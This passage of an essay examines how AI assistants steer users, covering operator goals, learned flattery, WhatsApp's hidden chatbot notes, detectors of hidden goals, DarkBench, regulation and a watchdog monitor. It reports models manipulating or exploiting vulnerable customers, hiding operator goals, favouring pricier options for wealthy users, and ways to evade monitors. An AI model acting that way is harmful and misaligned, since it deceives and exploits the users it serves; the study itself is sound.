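In the conversations about public policy, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to do so, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in success between the two conditions on most measures, though a large one would be expected if the tactics were what changed people's minds. The instructions to manipulate made the model more successful on one measure for investments and one for supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, and attempts to malign opponents with more.

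A model's tendency to manipulate was therefore a poor guide to its success. One likely reason is that the experiments counted every change of mind, including those that came from good arguments. This result is reassuring about manipulation but less so about steering, because a customer who hears only accurate points in favour of the operator's option can still end up choosing it. The results also varied a lot by subject. On investments, the model with only a goal was clearly more persuasive than the cards, but on supplements it did less than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

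Even experts often follow an assistant's lead. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse some data with an AI agent. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible methods the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case it could for that method. The specialists didn't know about the coin, and they chose the agent's method 86% of the time. Since both methods were defensible, they may have had no strong reason to resist, unlike the airline customer.

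Talking to an AI doesn't always change what people do. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to a person, or getting no advice. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations were about the same in all three groups. People's opinion of an adviser evidently doesn't predict its influence well. The chatbots' effects could also have cancelled out if they argued for different decisions, which wouldn't happen when an operator gives every copy of an assistant the same goal.

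### The notes in WhatsApp's help pages

Outsiders rarely see the instructions operators write, but in October 2026 some of WhatsApp's became public by accident. Saltman (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that his company, Redact, found text in WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on the screen. Redact read all 545 pages the help centre linked to and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Most were mundane, as Rijo (2026) also notes in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*.

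Two were more serious. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from their main phone, and only while their number still works. A hidden note covered customers who had lost either one. It told the AI to explain that WhatsApp would delete the account automatically after a period of inactivity, up to a year in the United States. It also included the instruction "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority," and barred the AI from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the customer could use another phone.

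The other note applied when somebody mentioned a lawyer or a court. It instructed the AI to suggest a qualified lawyer and not to refer to privacy laws, even if the customer had brought them up. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe says people can complain to a regulator, and names the law that gives them this right.

The notes were gone by 18 October. According to Saltman, WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug. A spokesperson added that the company wanted its chatbots to help people with WhatsApp and avoid legal questions.

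That is a reasonable explanation for the note about lawyers, because a chatbot that misquotes the law could do real damage. It is less convincing for the note about deleting accounts, because telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice and WhatsApp had already published the same information. Redact sells a service for deleting personal data, so it has an interest in making WhatsApp look bad, but the wording of the notes is clear without Redact's interpretation, and the Internet Archive has copies. The notes show what WhatsApp told the chatbot to do, but not how reliably it followed those instructions.

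These notes are closer to an ordinary dark pattern than to the airline's one-sentence goal. Somebody at WhatsApp, not the model, decided which options customers shouldn't hear about and wrote them down, much as a designer might leave a link off a page. The customer's position is much the same in both cases, however, because someone told only to wait can't tell that the chatbot has left something out.

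### Whether a conversation reveals who set the goal

Without such an accident, a customer or regulator usually has only the conversation to go on. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors, programs that classify text, to find out how well the conversation shows whether a reply exploits the customer's situation and whether an operator's goal was behind it.

The detectors did fairly well at recognising exploitation. Given equal numbers of exploitative and ordinary pushes, the best one was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it could also read the customer's message. General-purpose language models not trained for the task averaged at most 62%. It made little difference whether the assistant was hiding its goal.

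Detecting exploitation is harder when it is rare. In one of the more realistic tests, 91 of every 1,000 replies were exploitative pushes. One of the better detectors would find about 61 of them and wrongly flag about 32 other replies. On a real website with fewer exploitative replies, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged replies.

Tracing a push to an operator is a different problem, because models sometimes push the worse option even when no operator has given them a goal. Suppose one assistant in ten has a goal that its operator has told it to hide, and that all the assistants behave like the open models in the first table. In 1,000 conversations, the 100 with a hidden goal would produce about 26 pushes, and the other 900 would produce about 125. Only about 17% of the pushes would come from assistants with a hidden goal, so a single push would not be enough evidence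 for a regulator to accuse an operator.

The wording of a reply can provide more evidence. Jiang and colleagues measured how much by how often a detector rates a push from an assistant with a goal as more suspicious than a push from an assistant without one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of push | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant has a goal | 95% | 94% |
| Assistant has a goal and must hide it | 61% | 53% |

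The researchers had trained these detectors only on assistants that weren't hiding anything. Two human annotators also found the task difficult. They judged 50 pushes that included hidden goals and were right 56% and 66% of the time.

Training the detectors on a mixture that included hidden goals raised their score from 53% to 84%. But an auditor would have to know roughly how operators hide their goals. A detector trained on every kind of instruction except the one to hide the goal scored only 60% on open models, although examples of other ways of hiding a goal helped considerably. Even at 84%, a detector ranks about one pair in six incorrectly. It could help an auditor decide which companies to investigate, but its results would be weak evidence against any one of them.

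Assistants sometimes steer users in ways that look like an operator's doing, even though no operator told them to. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested 13 AI agents that chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for people whose e-mails or personal details they could read. Without being told to, eight of them systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier people than for others who made identical requests. Some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest option.

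The agents may have shown only the expensive ticket because they picked up the idea from their training text that rich people want comfort. That would be an error about what the user wanted rather than steering, but it would cost the user just as much, and the user might still suspect that the agent was earning a commission.

Asking the people who received the advice wouldn't settle the matter either. After the experiment, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's talking points when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

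### Models that favour their makers' products

In 2025, Esben Kran and his colleagues raised the same problem about the companies that develop models. They published DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts for testing whether language models use dark patterns. The prompts cover six categories, including sycophancy, attempts to keep the user talking, and brand bias, which means favouring the developer's own products. They concluded that companies had designed some models to favour their own products.

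The tests can show that a model does this, but not that anyone designed it to. If a company's chatbot recommends itself when a user asks for the best chatbot, its developers may have trained it to promote the company. Its name may also have appeared in thousands of training examples written to teach the model what it was. Or the product may be popular, and the model may be repeating what people wrote about it.

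The easiest way to test the popularity explanation is to ask rival companies' models the same question. Suppose company A's model recommends A's chatbot 60% of the time. If other companies' models recommend it 55% of the time, there is little favouritism to explain. If they recommend it only 10% of the time, popularity isn't a good explanation, and researchers should look at the training. Comparing the model with a version from before the company trained it as an assistant would help show when the preference appeared, but only the company's documents or staff could show that it was deliberate.

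*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test to 10 categories and 24 subcategories, with 2,088 examples in Chinese and English, and applied it to nearly 40 models. It also tested the reasoning that some models display before answering and found significant risks of manipulation there. The expanded test covers many more ways a model might steer people, but it does no more than the original test to show who intended the steering, because the evidence is still what the models write.

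Once such results are published, a developer that reads them and leaves the model alone can no longer say it didn't know, much like the streaming company after its support staff reported the confusing button.

### Dividing the responsibility

For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of replies from a language model in 11 situations, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked whom they would blame for the manipulation. Their answers included companies and developers, the model itself, and users, and they often thought the responsibility was shared or unclear. The paper's definition of a dark pattern in a language model does not require intent, since it covers strategies "whether intentional or emergent".

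Responsibility is fairly simple to assign in the WhatsApp case. Meta owns WhatsApp and, according to WIRED's headline, the chatbot, so the company that deployed the chatbot also wrote what it should leave out. In the airline example, the airline that set the goal and the developer that trained the model would share responsibility.

The airline's share of the responsibility resembles the cases Fogg had in mind when he wrote that computers inherit intent from people, because a person chose the goal, though nobody chose to use the customer's poverty against her. A manager who tells new sales staff to sell as many vouchers as possible, and never checks what they say to customers, is reckless about how they do it. The airline could have read some of the conversations, so it would be a weak excuse to say that it only wanted to promote vouchers, as any business may. The excuse would be weaker still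 if the airline had used the version of the instructions that awards points, since that version also tells the model to consider what the customer "believes, wants and fears".

Jiang and colleagues' results make it hard to accept any claim by the developer that it only sold a tool and the airline misused it. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the operator's option, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers with money trouble less than it exploited other customers, so developers can evidently build models that don't behave like the airline's assistant. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander held designers responsible for harm they could reasonably have predicted. A developer can predict that a model that takes advantage of poor customers in a published test will also do so for a paying operator.

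Holding the model responsible leaves the customer with nobody to ask for her $420, and it could let both companies avoid responsibility. Blaming the model is still understandable, since it came up with the argument, and an employee who did the same would deserve some of the blame. The comparison is limited, though, because an employee can be ashamed, resign or lose a job.

Users are the hardest to hold responsible, at least when the goal is hidden. Shneiderman wanted people to take responsibility for what they did with a computer because they could see what each action would do. The airline customer could see both options and their prices, but she couldn't see that the adviser she had asked for help was working for the other side.

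## What could hold a learned assistant to the non-steering ideal

In the 1990s, a designer could leave users' goals alone by choosing not to build features such as misleading buttons. That restraint isn't enough for a learned assistant, which can use tactics that nobody wrote. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about failed bookings, for example, their assistant learned to talk people out of booking, which none of the researchers had suggested.

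A remedy has to address steering that somebody intended as well as steering that training produced by accident. The airline in Jiang and colleagues' example chose to promote its voucher, and the model wrote the argument for it. A rule addressed to the airline may do nothing about accidental flattery, and better training may not stop the airline from telling the model to promote the voucher.

### What developers promise

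Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its assistant never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, whether by manipulating them or by hiding relevant facts, and to help people rather than flatter them. Anthropic addresses engagement more directly in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who cares about them, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

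Anthropic also limits operators, who may restrict what Claude talks about but may not turn it against its users. Whatever its instructions, Claude should not manipulate users with tactics such as false urgency, and it should tell them when there is something it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. If WhatsApp's chatbot had followed a rule like this, customers who had lost their phones would at least have learned that it was withholding something.

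On paper, these commitments cover both kinds of steering, although OpenAI's phrase about the assistant's own agenda fits learned flattery better than the voucher, which serves the airline's agenda. Jiang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether models comply. Of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4-mini often pushed the operator's goal and GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever did. OpenAI may have changed its rules or its training between the two, or the smaller model may be worse at following rules. A customer who had read the Model Spec couldn't have known from it which model the airline's assistant would resemble.

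A published rule is still useful, because a company can have another model grade replies against it during training. Outsiders can also cite the rule when they complain about a model's behavior, as they could when GPT-4o began flattering users despite OpenAI's own guidance against it.

### Changing what training rewards

The most direct way to change what an assistant learns is to change how its developer scores it. A company that rewards immediate approval could ask users to rate the advice again a month later, when they know how it turned out. The ratings below are invented.

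| Reply | Rating at once | Rating a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the later rating makes up a share *w* of the total score, honesty scores 0.6 + 0.2*w* and flattery scores 0.9 − 0.6*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.375. Even if a company gave the later rating a quarter of the weight, training would still favour flattery, which would score 0.75 against 0.65 for honesty.

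Even a large *w* won't help if users never notice the harm. Someone who didn't apologise after a quarrel because an assistant took his side may rate the assistant just as highly a month later.

To reduce flattery in GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI graded the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations like those people have with ChatGPT, and used the grades as a reward in training. On prompts designed to provoke excessive agreement, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. In OpenAI's early measurements of real use, sycophancy was 69% lower than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users. These results show that a developer can remove much of a learned habit by measuring it and training against it.

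OpenAI acknowledged that reducing flattery can make users less satisfied. Many people complained that GPT-5 seemed cold and asked for GPT-4o back, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers. It then made GPT-5 warmer and reported no increase in sycophancy in its tests. A company that stops training on users' clicks therefore still faces commercial pressure to please them, since they can complain or leave.

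Grading an assistant directly on a fault also works only if somebody has thought of that fault. Training with a grader that marks down compliments might produce an assistant that gives none but still agrees with everything the user says. Training can change the learned steering itself, but a developer may have to correct one tactic at a time.

Training can also prepare a model for operators who give it bad instructions. A developer could write practice conversations in which a business wants something that would harm its customer, and reward the model for giving honest advice anyway. GPT-6.1-sol shows that a model can resist such goals, though not how OpenAI achieved this. No developer is likely to go as far as the non-steering ideal, because a shoe shop won't pay for an assistant that is indifferent to whether anyone buys its shoes. A more realistic aim is a model that promotes the shoes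 honestly without using a customer's debts or worries to sell them.

### Tests that vary the user

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. It can keep that promise only if its tests can detect the problem. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and an assistant flatters three quarters of them and nobody else. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with vulnerable users and 15 cases of flattery, an overall rate of 1.5%, which would look excellent.

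A better test would use 500 pairs of conversations that differ only in what the user reveals about himself. The same assistant would flatter in about 375 of the vulnerable versions and hardly any of the others, a difference that would be easy to see. Jiang and colleagues used sentences about money and anxiety in this way, and they also compared replies with and without an operator's goal. A developer could run both comparisons before release to look for both learned and intended steering. But the testers must guess which details matter, and few people would think to vary a user's favourite colour, the clue that Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to use.

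### What the law would forbid

Training and testing depend on a developer's willingness to do them. Legislators have begun to regulate chatbots, mostly companion chatbots, and those in Europe have begun to regulate manipulative design in general.

| Law | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Tell users they are talking to an AI, respond properly to suicidal thoughts, remind minors to take breaks |
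| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Avoid chatbot behaviour likely to make minors emotionally dependent |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Avoid manipulative interfaces, let users switch off addictive features |

SB 243 applies to chatbots that can sustain a social relationship with their users. An operator must make clear that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, so they needn't wait for a regulator to act, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

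An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps people playing slot machines, but legislators removed this restriction. The remaining provisions have little to do with either kind of steering. A companion can flatter a lonely user for hours as long as it has disclosed that it is an AI. The law also exempts bots used only for customer service, such as the airline's.

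Disclosure is a weak defence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see chatbots as human, recommends it as a basic safeguard but warns that it may not be enough. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked just as well on people who knew it came from an AI. The problem extends beyond companions. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that an assistant was steering them towards sponsored products, and labelling the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect.

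The KIDS Act would go further. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Article 14 would require providers to avoid design features and "system behaviors" that simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. It would cover general chatbots open to minors as well as dedicated companions. Because the rule concerns behaviour and its likely effect, a provider couldn't excuse a chatbot that simulates such a relationship by showing that nobody designed it to. Roeingh objects that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, which can produce such behaviour. This may matter less than it seems, since a provider required to prevent a behaviour would have to change the training if training caused it.

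Proving a violation would be harder. In Roeingh's example, a companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, and promises to always be there. No single message looks harmful, and the dependency may take months to develop, but providers would have to assess the risk before release.

The proposal would also stop chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. This would remove many of the clues an assistant could use to identify vulnerable users, whether it had learned to exploit such users or an operator had told it to. Roeingh points out that a chatbot may also need those clues, for instance when a child mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before. The safety exception covers that case, but the provider would have to decide in advance what to remember.

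Australia's government has proposed banning chatbots that create "emotional intimacy", and critics have called the plan "Orwellian" censorship (TechRadar, *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*). Rules about what a chatbot may say to adults will attract this objection more than rules about button design, because some adults want the intimacy.

### The Digital Fairness Act and learned behaviour

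The Digital Fairness Act covers adults too. The Commission argues that the existing directive on unfair commercial practices predates the attention economy, and its proposal would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The regulation would keep the ban on misleading and aggressive practices. It would also let the Commission enforce some of the rules itself, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

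The general ban on manipulative interfaces depends on a design's likely effect, not on intent, so it could in principle cover learned steering. It is less clear whether an assistant's sentences are part of an "interface". *Digital Fairness Act: divieti per social media e chatbot AI* (Colantuoni, 2026) lists the ten blacklisted practices, based on press reports of a leaked draft. Most concern screens and forms, such as confusing double negatives and hidden renewal terms. But three could easily occur in conversation: wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative, presenting a refusal as a bad choice, and pressing people to change a decision they have made. A chatbot that imitated WhatsApp's hidden note about deleting accounts would come close to the first.

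The airline's assistant is a harder case, because it said nothing false about the voucher. The proposal protects people when a "specific misfortune or circumstance" of sufficient gravity impairs their judgement, but being short of money might not be grave enough. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that anybody can be vulnerable at times, for instance because of financial pressure or exhaustion, and that companies can detect it. Jiang and colleagues' results support her, since one sentence about money changed what most of the models did.

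Article 17 would require companies to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. Stanciuc reports that the duty covers features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to have this effect. It would therefore apply to a company that knew its system had learned to encourage compulsive use and kept that behavior. Sibony and colleagues note that continuing to use a service would also count as a commercial decision. The law could therefore apply to an assistant that keeps people talking without selling them anything.

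An off switch is a poor fit for learned flattery because, unlike autoplay, flattery isn't a separate feature that anyone can disconnect. A company could offer a setting that instructs the model to be more critical, but it would have to test whether the model followed the instruction.

Domínguez de Olazábal mainly criticizes the proposal for leaving too much of the work to users. The Commission considered making companies turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in, but supporters who chose to respond don't represent the public. Her comparison with cookie banners is more persuasive. Companies made refusing cookies tedious, and people's annoyance then became an argument against the privacy rules.

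Other critics also find the proposal too weak. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes one who accused the Commission of choosing "to bow to the tech bros". Businesses have reason to complain that it is too demanding, since they would have only 12 months to redesign their interfaces once the law entered into force. That would be a short time to change a page, and possibly a very short time to find out what a model does in millions of conversations. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

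### A watchdog beside the chat

Poonsiriwong and her colleagues, including Pattie Maes, Shneiderman's opponent in the 1997 debate, tried to protect users during the conversation itself. Their AI Watchdog is an agent that monitors a chatbot on the user's behalf. It appears as an animated dog that sits beside the chat. A separate language model checks each of the chatbot's replies for five dark patterns. If it finds one, the dog barks and names the suspected pattern, and the user decides what to do.

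The researchers tested it on 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a presentation about social media. GPT-4o wrote the chatbot's replies live, but the researchers told it to use a dark pattern at five fixed points in each task. At one point it called a hotel "a boutique gem" and gave its rival a single plain sentence. Both hotels were real, and participants could check that the favoured one cost more and had lower ratings. Each dark pattern led to a choice, so the researchers could count how often people went along with it.

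One group had no watchdog. Two groups learned about the five patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The last two received no lesson, but the watchdog barked whenever it detected a pattern. People in one of these groups could dismiss the warning, while those in the other had to type a response before continuing.

Without the watchdog, people followed the chatbot's steer 71.7% of the time. Warnings they could dismiss reduced this to 53.7%, and no other version made a significant difference. The researchers had expected the compulsory response to work best, but people in that group still complied 63.0% of the time. With only about 30 people in each group, the difference between 53.7% and 63.0% could be due to chance, so we can't conclude that requiring a written response is worse.

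Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The successful warnings didn't increase flagging, and the people who received them didn't report being more aware of manipulation. Flattery was the hardest pattern to notice. People flagged 4% of the flattering replies and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with them.

This last figure also shows a problem with counting compliance. At those points, GPT-4o was instructed to work in a compliment and then make one suggestion. The suggestion may have been good, so accepting it didn't necessarily harm anyone. The experiment also had no group with an honest chatbot, so we don't know how many people would have accepted the same suggestions without the steering. And a barking dog might make people suspicious of everything, whereas a useful watchdog would leave their response to ordinary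 advice unchanged.

The watchdog applies equally to learned and intended steering, because it checks only what the chatbot wrote. But it can recognise only the patterns described in its instructions, and here those were fairly blatant. It would probably have missed the remark about tiring subtitles in Williams and colleagues' experiment, since the conversation never mentioned the failed booking. An operator could also run its assistant's replies through the same freely available model and keep only wording that it didn't flag.

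*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a similar tool that highlights manipulative language, explains the tactic and names a possible hidden incentive behind it. The tool may not be able to name incentives reliably, since it is hard to detect from a conversation whether an operator has given the assistant a goal. A wrong guess could lead users to distrust an honest shop.

Somebody also has to run the watchdog and read the conversations. The prototype sent them to a model on the researchers' server. Its designers chose a model with public weights so that later versions could run on the user's own computer, which would be better for privacy. Running the watchdog there would also prevent companies that might profit from the steering from controlling it.

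### Doing without the conversation

All these remedies assume that the assistant will remain conversational. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) propose using fewer conversational interfaces. They argue that a chatbot's single, confident reply hides the choices behind it, whereas a search engine shows several sources for the user to compare. They suggest replacing the empty text box with sliders, structured query forms, rule editors and adjustable simulations, with ordinary language as an extra. One of their examples is Anthropic's Claude Design, in which users change a generated design by direct manipulation.

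Suppose the airline replaced its assistant with a page showing two boxes of equal size, "Voucher, $150" and "Refund, $420". The page would have no room for an argument that the voucher suits someone with little money. It would ask only for a booking number, so the customer would never mention that she is poor. Neither learned nor intended tactics would work, because both depend on conversation, and most customers would take the refund.

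The older forms of steering would remain. The airline could tick the voucher in advance, and if a trained model decided which options to show first, it could learn to favour whatever earned most, as a recommender does. But a page that looks the same to everybody is much easier for an inspector to check than a million different conversations. This advantage is smaller if the visible controls sit on top of a chatbot, as in Shneiderman's proposed panel of check boxes. A user can set the tone to "critical" and still receive a page of prose that leaves out the refund.

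Returning to visible controls would mean designing a page for each task, while a chatbot can attempt requests that nobody planned for. Users would also have to find the right page and express what they want in its terms, the burden that made Maes want agents. Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversation benefits language learners, people with certain disabilities and others who struggle with ordinary interfaces. For a blind customer, or one who can't work out which of six forms applies to a cancelled flight, the assistant may be the only practical way to get any refund. Ghosh and colleagues object to chat becoming the only option, and they leave testing the alternatives to later research.

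Some questions also don't suit a form. A woman who wants to know whether she treated her sister badly needs to explain what happened, and flattery does some of its worst harm in reply to questions like hers. For these questions, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could offer several perspectives instead of one answer. This helps only if the perspectives differ, and Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which models from different companies, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers.

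*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea by proposing that several personas answer the user at once. A persona assigned to take the sister's side could tell the woman something a single flattering assistant would leave out. This arrangement would offer less protection against an operator, because an airline could instruct every persona to recommend the voucher.
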